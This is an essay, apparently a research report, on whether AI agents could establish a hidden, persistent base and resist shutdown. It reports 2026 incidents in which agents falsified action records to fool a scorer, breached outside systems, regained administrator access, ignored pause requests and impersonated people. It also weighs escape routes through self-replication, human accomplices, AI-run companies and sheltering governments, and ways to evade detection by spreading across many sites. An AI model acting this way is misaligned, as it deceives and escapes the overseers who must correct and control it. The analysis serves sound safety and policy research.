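The agents had little protection. Their activity stayed secret mainly because nobody who understood its importance was looking at it, and they did much more to deceive the scorer than to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and all the falsification was small in scale. The agents expected the scorer to read those records, but human investigators would rely on them too.

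The comparison with a base is weakest on duration. Almost all of the agents ran on machines that OpenAI had assigned to the test, and they stopped when their runs ended. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had finished, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The agents had also found little that was useful for fooling the scorer. The project could not have continued for long unless OpenAI kept launching new agents. The six groups of programs that staff shut down were a very small step towards something more independent.

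But the project outlasted individual agents. An agent normally loses what it has learned when its run ends, but here it could leave notes for others. One agent read the notes of another that had been given the same task, then began organising hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. So a group of agents could conceivably keep its position in a company's systems even while none of its members was running.

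METR's conclusions from March held up reasonably well. Agents started an unauthorised project, and it collapsed when OpenAI made a serious effort to end it. However, almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the board and that effort. Staff had found the board twice in that time, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't see the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI then took ten days from the alert on 19 July to shut down the last version of the model, and it doesn't suggest that an agent had hidden that version.

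OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have worked. Elsewhere in the company, it uses software that reads agents' reasoning, but it had not applied that software to this test. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and software set-up used for ordinary ChatGPT users.

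These are good reasons to think the incident was avoidable, but they come from hindsight. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June led staff to the right place but the test continued. OpenAI has since required this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

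### The British tests, the German wiki and the Medicare portal

The other well-known incidents of 2026 involved outside computers, and none came as close to a base.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents had acted outside the intended scope of a test while attempting a cybersecurity challenge. According to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, AISI found 19 such actions, spread over ten of 122 runs with seven models. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and one using GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

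In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented several online identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under another name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual network traffic, declared a security incident, and found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the agents hadn't broken out of any containment.

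The only things left afterwards were accounts and files that later agents could have reused. The attempt to win over a stranger is still relevant to bases outside the company, because an AI renting servers through other people would need to deceive or persuade someone.

In the second case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to help one another with their tasks. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that from 26 May they made some of their edits under a name that looked the same as an administrator's. The story became public in September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. The agents had gained a shared memory outside the company but no computing power, because a wiki can store notes but can't run a model. If OpenAI had stopped running the agents, their messages would have stayed on the wiki, but the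 agents could not have kept running there.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delays in the wiki and Medicare cases point to a weakness that has little to do with the agents' skill. Courts and regulators can't stop an AI they don't know about, even if they are entitled to. A company that finds something wrong on its own servers and keeps quiet helps hide the AI from everyone outside, whether or not it means to.

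### How common such behaviour is

Nobody has a reliable count of how often agents overstep like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report. METR wants the companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones to learn what motivated the agents and how training or deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would run or at least review these investigations.

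METR's president, Chris Painter, argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His written testimony covers the Hugging Face attack, patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, publishes the most frequently updated public figures on AI loss of control incidents. It recorded more than 300 in July, almost double the number in June, and more than 1,600 in 2026 by late August (The News International, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high*, 2026). In some, AI systems allegedly pretended to be the people controlling them, or copied a user's writing style to grant themselves permission. Most incidents did no significant harm, but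 the researchers say a growing share show more severe deception.

These figures have the same weakness as Shaffer Shane and colleagues' earlier count, because both depend on what people choose to post on X. The number of posts could rise because agents are behaving worse, more people are using them, or a famous incident has made people more eager to share their own. Each post is also one user's account of what happened.

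The figures are almost irrelevant to whether an AI could secure a base inside an AI company. Employees are unlikely to post about a security problem in their employer's research cluster, and an AI that had hidden there would produce no posts. The figures are better evidence that agents often disregard instructions than that any are close to securing a base.

### The objection to "rogue"

Some people think it is misleading to describe these incidents as AI going rogue. Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures more important issues. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." AI systems have found unintended shortcuts for many years, and in her view such talk risks hiding the human decisions that made the incidents possible. She thinks a more immediate danger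 is that people will deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm.

Human decisions mattered at OpenAI. People there set tasks that may have had no solution, ran the test without the company's usual monitoring, and let it continue after finding the message board. OpenAI's responsibility is now the subject of a lawsuit. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to forbid the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley suggested that AI developers should pay for whatever damage their systems cause.

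But Mitchell's description doesn't fit everything that happened. OpenAI's first message board grew out of training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent trying to fill in a spreadsheet needed files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through an internal service to get them. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left the first note. In AISI's tests, some agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

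Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also told Stokel-Walker that the same behaviour is appearing at several developers. He said the developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of it but still haven't managed to.

Another version of the objection concerns motive. A commenter on a forum post about the Hugging Face attack suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that they communicated with each other and hid information because this helped. This explains most of the evidence, including the agents' long effort to defeat a check that didn't exist.

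It explains less well why some agents lowered their own chances of success. Wijk and colleagues found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help other agents. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their tasks and began gaining access and collecting login details and information that might be useful to the group. Omohundro predicted instrumental goals of this kind, and nobody had told the agents to pursue them.

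Whether agents could gain a secure base doesn't depend on whether "rogue" is a good word for them, which remains unsettled. If agents permanently took over a company's servers to pass a test, the company would still have lost its servers. The agents' motive would mainly affect how long they tried to keep them.

### How a small deployment might grow

Cotra was more alarmed by the Hugging Face attack than METR's conclusions in the spring might suggest. Speaking for herself rather than METR, Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that within six months (by about the end of February 2027), frontier agents will likely be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company.

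She thinks such a deployment could plausibly end with the agents taking over the company. Agents would weaken the company's security and monitoring to make their work easier, and bring newer models into the group as the company developed them. The newer models would be better at hiding and expanding the deployment. As employees handed more of their work to AI, the group could end up running the company and deciding what its next models were like. By this stage, the agents would not need to steal computing power, because the company would keep buying chips and giving them to the agents.

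Cotra also says that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. That fraction is hard to interpret, but the changes she lists are more concrete. There were far more agents, and they cooperated, were more deceptive, and pursued misaligned goals that were more ambitious and took longer. She thinks a second jump of the same size could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a deployment going.

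That last step is the most doubtful. The agents had gone from pursuing goals for minutes to pursuing them for days, but the goals still concerned a test, and METR had found no real case of an agent making an egregious bid for long-term power. The agents' willingness to help the group is the best evidence for Cotra's view, since a group can have a use for servers long after any one member has finished its task. But nobody has yet seen agents stay loyal to such a group when there was no test to pass.

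The attack also exposed weaknesses that would make it hard for agents to keep a secret. They blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent hesitated to attack Hugging Face because it recognised that it had no authority to, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Investigators could presumably manipulate agents in the same way by posting messages of their own.

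Other agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical", and some took destructive action to stop others transferring private data. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project to a person, the chance that none of them did would be 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. But copies of one model aren't independent, because they share the same weights and tend to reason alike. A model inclined to keep quiet might therefore do so in nearly every copy. In the busiest part of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in.

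Growth in the number of agents could make a deployment harder to find. Kokotajlo told the Senate that if the big companies automate AI research, they will have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He puts the chance of that automation at about 50% by the end of 2028. People would then be like a board of directors over a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on explanations written by AIs to understand what was happening. METR's reassurance about active investigations holds only if somebody trustworthy can carry one out. If most of the investigators were copies of the model under suspicion, the company would need other models, or a lot of human work, to check their findings.

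OpenAI's agents left investigators a lot of evidence, because they wrote down their plans and mostly didn't try to hide them from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden their plans if they had been focused on fooling human investigators instead of a scorer. She isn't sure there will be another warning this clear, because agents that hid their plans would leave fewer traces and a company might play down what it found.

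## Whether an AI could hold a base through companies, people or governments

An AI hiding on its developer's servers is safe only until the developer searches thoroughly. Moving outside the company would get it away from the people best placed to stop it, but it would lose free chips, power and technicians, and would have to deal with outside suppliers, who usually want to know who their customers are.

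### Moving to other computers

Some people who write takeover scenarios think an AI of roughly human ability can't succeed unless it first copies its weights to a data centre that its developer doesn't control. Such an AI can't outwit everybody, so someone will probably notice it eventually. The developer can end the attempt alone if every copy runs on its own machines, but it has to find any copy running elsewhere and get somebody else to switch it off, perhaps in a country that doesn't want to help. On this view, stopping a model from accessing its own weights would block nearly every route to a takeover.

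An AI probably wouldn't need to steal its own weights to hold a base. In Cotra's scenario, agents gradually take over a company from the inside, so the weights never have to leave. An agent might also leave without its weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a forum post, describes agents that consist of a few text files and a program that sends requests to a language model running somewhere else. Copying text files is much easier than stealing weights, but an agent like this stops working if the company that runs the model cuts it off. The post doesn't treat such agents as a likely threat to humanity's existence.

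AISI, the British government institute, has a benchmark called RepliBench for measuring whether a model could copy itself and keep going. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divide the problem into four domains:

- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
- getting the weights out of the developer's systems
- setting up a working copy on new hardware
- keeping that copy running for a long time

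Black and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models on them in 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the families, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet it if the tries are independent, and in a real escape any failure might alert somebody. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass financial companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that these models were not a credible threat but were improving quickly.

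The newest scores are in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and staying installed. To escape in practice, a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. AISI had announced no newer scores by late October 2026, so RepliBench provides little evidence about current models.

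Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiments with maths problems, also put AI agents on a network of vulnerable computers and told them to break in and copy themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In one run, a fairly small model left working copies in Canada, Finland and India. Each move took about 50 minutes. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the results might look much less alarming in a business with even moderate monitoring.

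In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes, because their security is often poor. They think small models could be months away from spreading across such devices by themselves. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

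They also expect such a population to grow slowly, doubling over a period of days. If it doubled every five days, people would have to remove about 13% of the copies each day to stop it growing. This could be a serious nuisance, since the population could not be switched off from one central place. But a model small enough for a TV box would be far less capable than Karnofsky's scientists and financial traders. The most capable models need data-centre chips, whose owners are much more likely to notice an intruder.

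An AI that copied itself would tend to be either weak and spread across many machines, or capable and running in a few places where it is easy to notice. It might get onto a new machine without dealing with anyone, but staying there is harder, because monitoring or a software update could expose or remove it, and the owner might investigate a high electricity bill.

### Human allies

An AI could get servers without breaking into any if people rented them for it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines AIs giving their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, then asking them to acquire servers and property. Since the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it very hard to see what was going on. The AIs might deceive or blackmail these allies, or sincerely tell them that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat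 those who helped them better.

The easiest allies to find would be people who didn't know they were working for an AI. Many people do remote work for clients they have never met, and an AI that paid on time would look like any other client. These workers couldn't reveal that their client was an AI, but they would have no loyalty to it and would probably stop if a bank or the police started asking questions. For a large base, somebody would also have to sign leases and explain where the money came from. A person who knew the truth could prepare better answers, but would be taking a much greater risk and could give the AI away at any time.

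The best evidence on whether AI could talk people into helping comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, a person or an AI tried to change a participant's opinion about a British policy issue. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. The table gives the change in opinion, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

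| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

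The fourth experiment is closer to recruitment because it involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

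This shows that an AI can persuade strangers to give small sums, and do it better than professionals. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could recruit accomplices. Save the Children is a well-known charity, and giving it a few pence is legal and makes most people feel good, whereas an accomplice might have to hide things from the authorities for years. The effects also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. An AI could keep talking to its allies, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

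They also found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people were hardly any more likely to feel their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. This finding is more worrying for this route because it would help an AI pretending to be a legitimate business.

An AI also doesn't need to persuade the average person, because it could approach thousands of people and keep the few who agree. But anyone it approaches might report it. Suppose an AI asks 10,000 people for help with something suspicious, one in 1,000 agrees, and one in 100 tells the authorities. It gets ten recruits and a hundred reports. The police already receive so many reports about online scams that they might not follow these up, but the AI can't rely on that.

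In AISI's tests, an agent used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff contained the whole incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

Once a group exists, informers are probably the biggest danger to it. If 20 people know the secret and each has a 5% chance of revealing it in a given year, it has a 36% chance of surviving the year and less than a 1% chance of surviving five years. With three people, those chances are 86% and 46%. These numbers are only illustrative, and people who had committed crimes together might keep quiet for longer. Still, an AI would probably do better with a handful of committed allies and many contractors who know nothing. That might be enough to rent a small cluster, but building something the size of the million-agent base, with its own technicians and heavy power connection, would be much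 harder.

### A company that an AI runs

A company can own property and sign contracts in its own name. If an AI controlled one, its human helpers wouldn't have to own anything on its behalf.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already lets a program control a company that has no owners. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he notes that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank or a human owner. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a flexible type of business whose owners, called members, write an operating agreement that sets out how the company makes decisions. A founder could write one under which the company does whatever a certain program decides, and then leave. The company would then have no members, and the program would in effect have the company's rights.

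Bayern thought this could be a useful legal structure for software that already acts independently, and he wasn't describing a takeover. His general principle, in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), is that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output. The law doesn't have to recognise the software as a person, because the company is already a legal person.

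Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, was much more alarmed, arguing in a 2018 article that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A company would also give an AI an identity to hide behind. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one government's rules by moving to a place whose government wants its registration fees. LoPucki therefore doubted that any single government could enforce a ban.

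Other lawyers doubt that Bayern's method would work. Under a model law that many states have based their own on, an LLC normally has to wind up after 90 days in a row without a member. After studying the statutes and case law, Matthew Scherer rejected the memberless version but agreed that an AI might effectively control an LLC in another way. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) responds to critics who expect judges to find some way to block the result because it is too strange, because judges fear robots, or because law exists to protect people.

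Bayern's most interesting reply is that having a human member may not make much difference. In a blog post, Bayern (2019) asks how a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so never act. This seems right, and it makes the legal puzzle about memberless companies less important to whether an AI could hold a secure base. An AI with one owner who signs whatever it produces has most of the advantages of a memberless company and attracts less attention.

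Bayern also thinks that if one jurisdiction allows such companies, they can probably operate in others, because courts usually judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the place where it was formed. According to a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2016), this is less certain, because countries recognise each other's types of company partly because they are familiar with how people use them, and may not tolerate a very unfamiliar use.

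Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have legislated against AI personhood. But these laws don't obviously stop a company from following an AI's decisions, since the AI would be claiming no rights of its own. Scholars writing in Technical.ly note that LLC laws in several states don't require people to oversee a company's operations, and that in some states an LLC can be left without a human owner, for instance if all the partners die.

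Legal personhood is poor protection. A company's rights come from the state, and a court can freeze its assets or order it to close. Registration also gives officials a name, an address and tax returns to examine. A company could help an AI acquire a base and make it look normal, but the AI would need something else to keep the authorities away if they found out and acted.

### Whether the company could pay its way

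Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider whether an AI could support itself financially. Their "self-sovereign agent" earns money, buys its own computing power and keeps operating without human participation. They describe four levels of independence. A first-level agent depends on a sponsor for everything. A second-level agent earns at least as much as it spends, but whoever hosts it can still switch it off. A third-level agent can start new copies elsewhere faster than people remove them. A fourth-level agent can also change its own code and strategies as conditions change.

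Qu and colleagues regard such agents as a near-term possibility, but the earnings they report are modest. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and made about $200. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some set-ups. Running it continuously would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 of the $200 for everything else. On a benchmark of complete freelance projects, such as architectural design and game development, an agent produced acceptable work only 2.5% of the time.

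Those results and the best-known trial of an AI shopkeeper are both from 2025. In that trial, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the model lost roughly a fifth of what it started with. It gave discounts to staff who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Agents have become far more capable since, though recent ones still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

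For a large base, raising the money to start might be harder than covering the running costs. The million-agent base in the earlier example would spend only about $95 a year per agent on electricity and replacement chips, but its first chips would cost $700 million. A new company with no record would have trouble raising that much without investors, who would want to know who was running it.

Banks would also ask who is behind an account, and Qu and colleagues say that agents face serious difficulty with ordinary banking because they have no personal identity. Cryptocurrency avoids part of this problem, and some sellers of computing power accept it, but a landlord or an electricity company is likely to want a bank account and a responsible person. Tax and audit are probably easier, because an AI could keep excellent accounts and many small private companies never need an outside audit.

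The company is therefore most likely to fail when somebody asks to meet the person in charge. A company openly run by an AI, with willing human directors, would pass this test, but a hidden AI would need a person to stand in for it. It would again have to find an ally who will keep its secret.

### A government that shelters the AI

A government could solve several of these problems at once, because it can provide land and electricity, exempt a site from inspection, and imprison people who talk about it. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might make a deal with a government to help defend territory, or threaten political leaders until they cooperate.

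A government might shelter an AI in exchange for help with weapons research, spying or its economy. Rivalry between countries makes such a deal more plausible, since an AI that had escaped from an American company could offer to work against the United States. The company's requests to switch it off might then make it seem more valuable to the government sheltering it. Some governments tolerate criminal hackers as long as they attack only foreigners, which is a partial precedent.

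A government may not need a fugitive AI, because it could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. AISI found that two recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An escaped AI would have to be much better than the open models to justify the diplomatic risk of hosting it. Most governments also have little computing power to offer, since most AI chips have gone to the United States and China. A small country could still host a base of some size, but it would probably have to import the chips.

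The AI would also have to reveal itself to officials before it had any protection. They might accept its offer, hand the AI back in exchange for something from its developer's government, or copy its weights and try to retrain it. Even if they kept the bargain, they would control the base at this stage because they would control its power supply.

That could change as the government came to depend on the AI. If the AI ran the country's air defences and intelligence analysis, switching it off would leave the country exposed, perhaps to a rival that had been angered by the original deal. Officials would also need some way of checking its advice. A government that sheltered the AI because it lacked experts of its own would be badly placed to do this, and might end up asking the AI to assess itself. The AI could also make itself useful to one faction against another, so that any minister who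 proposed shutting it down would be threatening powerful colleagues. (Leaders who seize power with AI that really does obey them are a different danger.)

A government sheltering the AI could waive ordinary checks on identity, banking and tax. The base could still be exposed by other people in the government or by foreign intelligence services, which would be very interested in a secret data centre. Defectors have revealed state secrets before, and a base that needed thousands of imported chips would leave a trail outside the country. But discovery would do less damage to this base than to a rented warehouse, because foreign governments might hesitate to attack a sovereign country even if they knew exactly where the AI was.

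The first bargain therefore looks like the hardest part of this route. The AI needs officials who want something it offers, can't get that elsewhere, and trust the AI enough to take the risk. There is no public evidence that any AI has tried to make such a deal, and the argument rests almost entirely on imagined scenarios. This route is the least tested of those outside the developer, although a base that got through the early stages this way could be the best protected.

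## Why an established base might be hard to shut down, and what governments could do

Officials at Britain's Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI risk, whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut turned the answer into an essay, *Can't we just unplug it?*, which mostly leaves aside why an AI might resist and concentrates on the practical difficulty of switching something off. It lists six properties that add to the difficulty:

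- *Rapidity.* The thing gains power faster than people can react.
- *Imperceptibility.* People don't notice its power, or the harm it will do, until too late.
- *Robustness.* It has no single part that people can remove to stop the whole.
- *Dependence.* People would lose something they value if it stopped.
- *Defence.* It can strike back at anyone who tries to stop it, or threaten to.
- *Expansionism.* It copies itself or grows, which tends to bring the other five.

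Sourbut thinks an AI could be very hard to unplug if it had enough of any one of several properties. Most of the examples are unrelated to AI. Flash floods are rapid, ant colonies are robust, and whole economies depend on large banks. An AI with an established base might have several of these properties, though people have some way of working against each.

### Finding the base

The first obstacle to shutting down the AI is finding it. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect an AI smarter than people to hide its plans until it can escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute,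 adds that a model might deliberately do badly on safety tests so that its developers wouldn't know it could escape.

Both arguments are mainly about the moment of escape. A base has to stay hidden for much longer, and AIs of roughly human ability would make mistakes. OpenAI's agents, for instance, drew attention to their message board by crashing the service that hosted it.

Growth also makes a base easier to find, though perhaps not soon enough. Suppose a base starts with one rack of 72 chips and doubles in size every three months. For most of the first year it would use less electricity than a hospital. By the end of the second year it would have 256 racks and could run about a million agents on a cheap model. So investigators would have roughly a year when the base was big enough to stand out but still well short of its final size. Sourbut points out that exponential growth often goes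 unnoticed at first and then seems very sudden.

### One building or 240

Software engineers try hard to avoid single points of failure. According to Sourbut, they even plan for somebody pulling out the power cable. AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build systems that survive the loss of a machine, and an AI trying to protect itself would likewise have reason to keep spare copies.

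Suppose the million-agent base from the earlier example has all 17,400 of its chips in one warehouse, and the authorities know the address. They can have the network provider cut the connection, so that the AI can't send copies of itself elsewhere, and then have the electricity company cut the power. Backup generators might keep the chips running for a while, but police can stop fuel deliveries and enter the building. The owner would lose a lot of money, but the shutdown would affect few other people.

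Now suppose the same AI has put one rack in each of 240 ordinary offices, and nobody has a list. Each rack can run about 4,100 agents. If the authorities search for all the sites at once, and have the same independent chance of finding each one, the results look like this:

| Chance of finding each site | Chance of finding all 240 | Average number missed | Agents still running |
|---|---|---|---|
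| 90% | 1 in 100 billion | 24 | 99,000 |
| 99% | 9% | 2.4 | 9,900 |
| 99.7% | 49% | 0.7 | 3,000 |

Investigators would probably miss some sites, but finding 99 in every 100 would cut a million agents to about ten thousand. If the survivors doubled their server racks every three months, they would need about 20 months to get back to a million, while the authorities looked for them.

Spreading out makes the base very hard to remove completely, but it also makes it harder to keep secret. If each office has a 5% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that all 240 stay hidden is less than 1 in 200,000. Once investigators find one rack, they can follow its payments and network traffic to others. An AI that used the same front company for every lease could lose all its offices to a single audit.

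Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They think it would be fairly straightforward to shut down AI systems that were confined to data centres, but they aren't sure it would be possible at all if the systems had spread widely across personal computers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads.

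### People who would lose by a shutdown

A known base may survive because people don't want to close it. Sourbut points out that the question "can we unplug it?" doesn't specify who "we" are. People whose jobs or comfort depend on a system have a reason to oppose switching it off, as with fossil fuels. Sourbut expects dependence to cause the earliest problems with unplugging AI. Some of this dependence would be economic, but perhaps as much would come from people who are attached to an AI as a friend or partner, or who worry about its welfare.

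Economic dependence protects an AI only if that AI is hard to replace. A company that uses AI for its accounts can often switch to a rival's model, so the whole economy could depend on AI without depending on any particular one. A base would have this protection only if it supplied something its customers couldn't quickly get elsewhere. Customers can also keep backups, or staff who still know how to do the work by hand, but these cost money every year and may never be needed.

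An AI's owners have the most to lose from shutting it down. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. They argue that when tests showed AIs planning to steal their own weights, the companies found reasons to dismiss each case, such as that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. Some of those reasons were good, since many of the tests were contrived. But a company that profits from an AI is poorly placed to judge when those reasons stop being good enough.

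A government can decide whether to shut the AI down instead of leaving that decision to the owner. It can also make a shutdown less costly by ordering competitors to stop too, so that a responsible company doesn't lose its customers to a less responsible one.

### Pauses and halt orders at OpenAI

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence that companies will stop work voluntarily. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and had put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company says it won't pass this on to customers.

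OpenAI paused training again in September. It linked the pause to an incident on 20 September in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that news of the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents in which its agents acted unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

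Both pauses affected models in development, not the products that customers were paying for. They show that a company will accept some delay and expense, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares's account would suggest, but they don't show that it would give up its main income. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping altogether. Anthropic argues that its safeguards already prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary.

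A company that decides to shut down an AI also needs a kill switch that works. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's failed in the September incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a better switch, a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Deciding to shut the agents down takes much longer than carrying out the order. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed its monitoring to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so about an hour could pass before the agents stop, with the switch accounting for only 1% of that time. This is still much faster than the response in the summer, when almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and a serious effort to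 end their project.

A switch like this works only on jobs that run under the company's control. It would be very useful against a base on OpenAI's own servers, provided the agents hadn't tampered with it, but it couldn't stop a copy running on somebody else's computers. It also doesn't delete what the agents have written and stored, which later agents might find.

### Doubt about what is happening

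An off switch that works quickly doesn't help if people can't agree on whether to use it. The evidence may be ambiguous, and an AI could make it more so. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that AIs might talk their overseers out of switching them off.

An AI that can win over managers is harder to shut down if they must all agree than if any one of them can give the order. Suppose there are five managers, and the AI has a 20% chance of winning over each of them, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the shutdown goes ahead only a third of the time. If any one of them can order it, the AI must win over all five to prevent it, and the shutdown goes ahead more than 99.9% of the time. But any one of them can then also order a shutdown by mistake, which is tolerable for a training run that can restart the next day, but not for a national power grid.

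RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how officials might handle this kind of doubt. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior American officials advising the president. Current or former government staff filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

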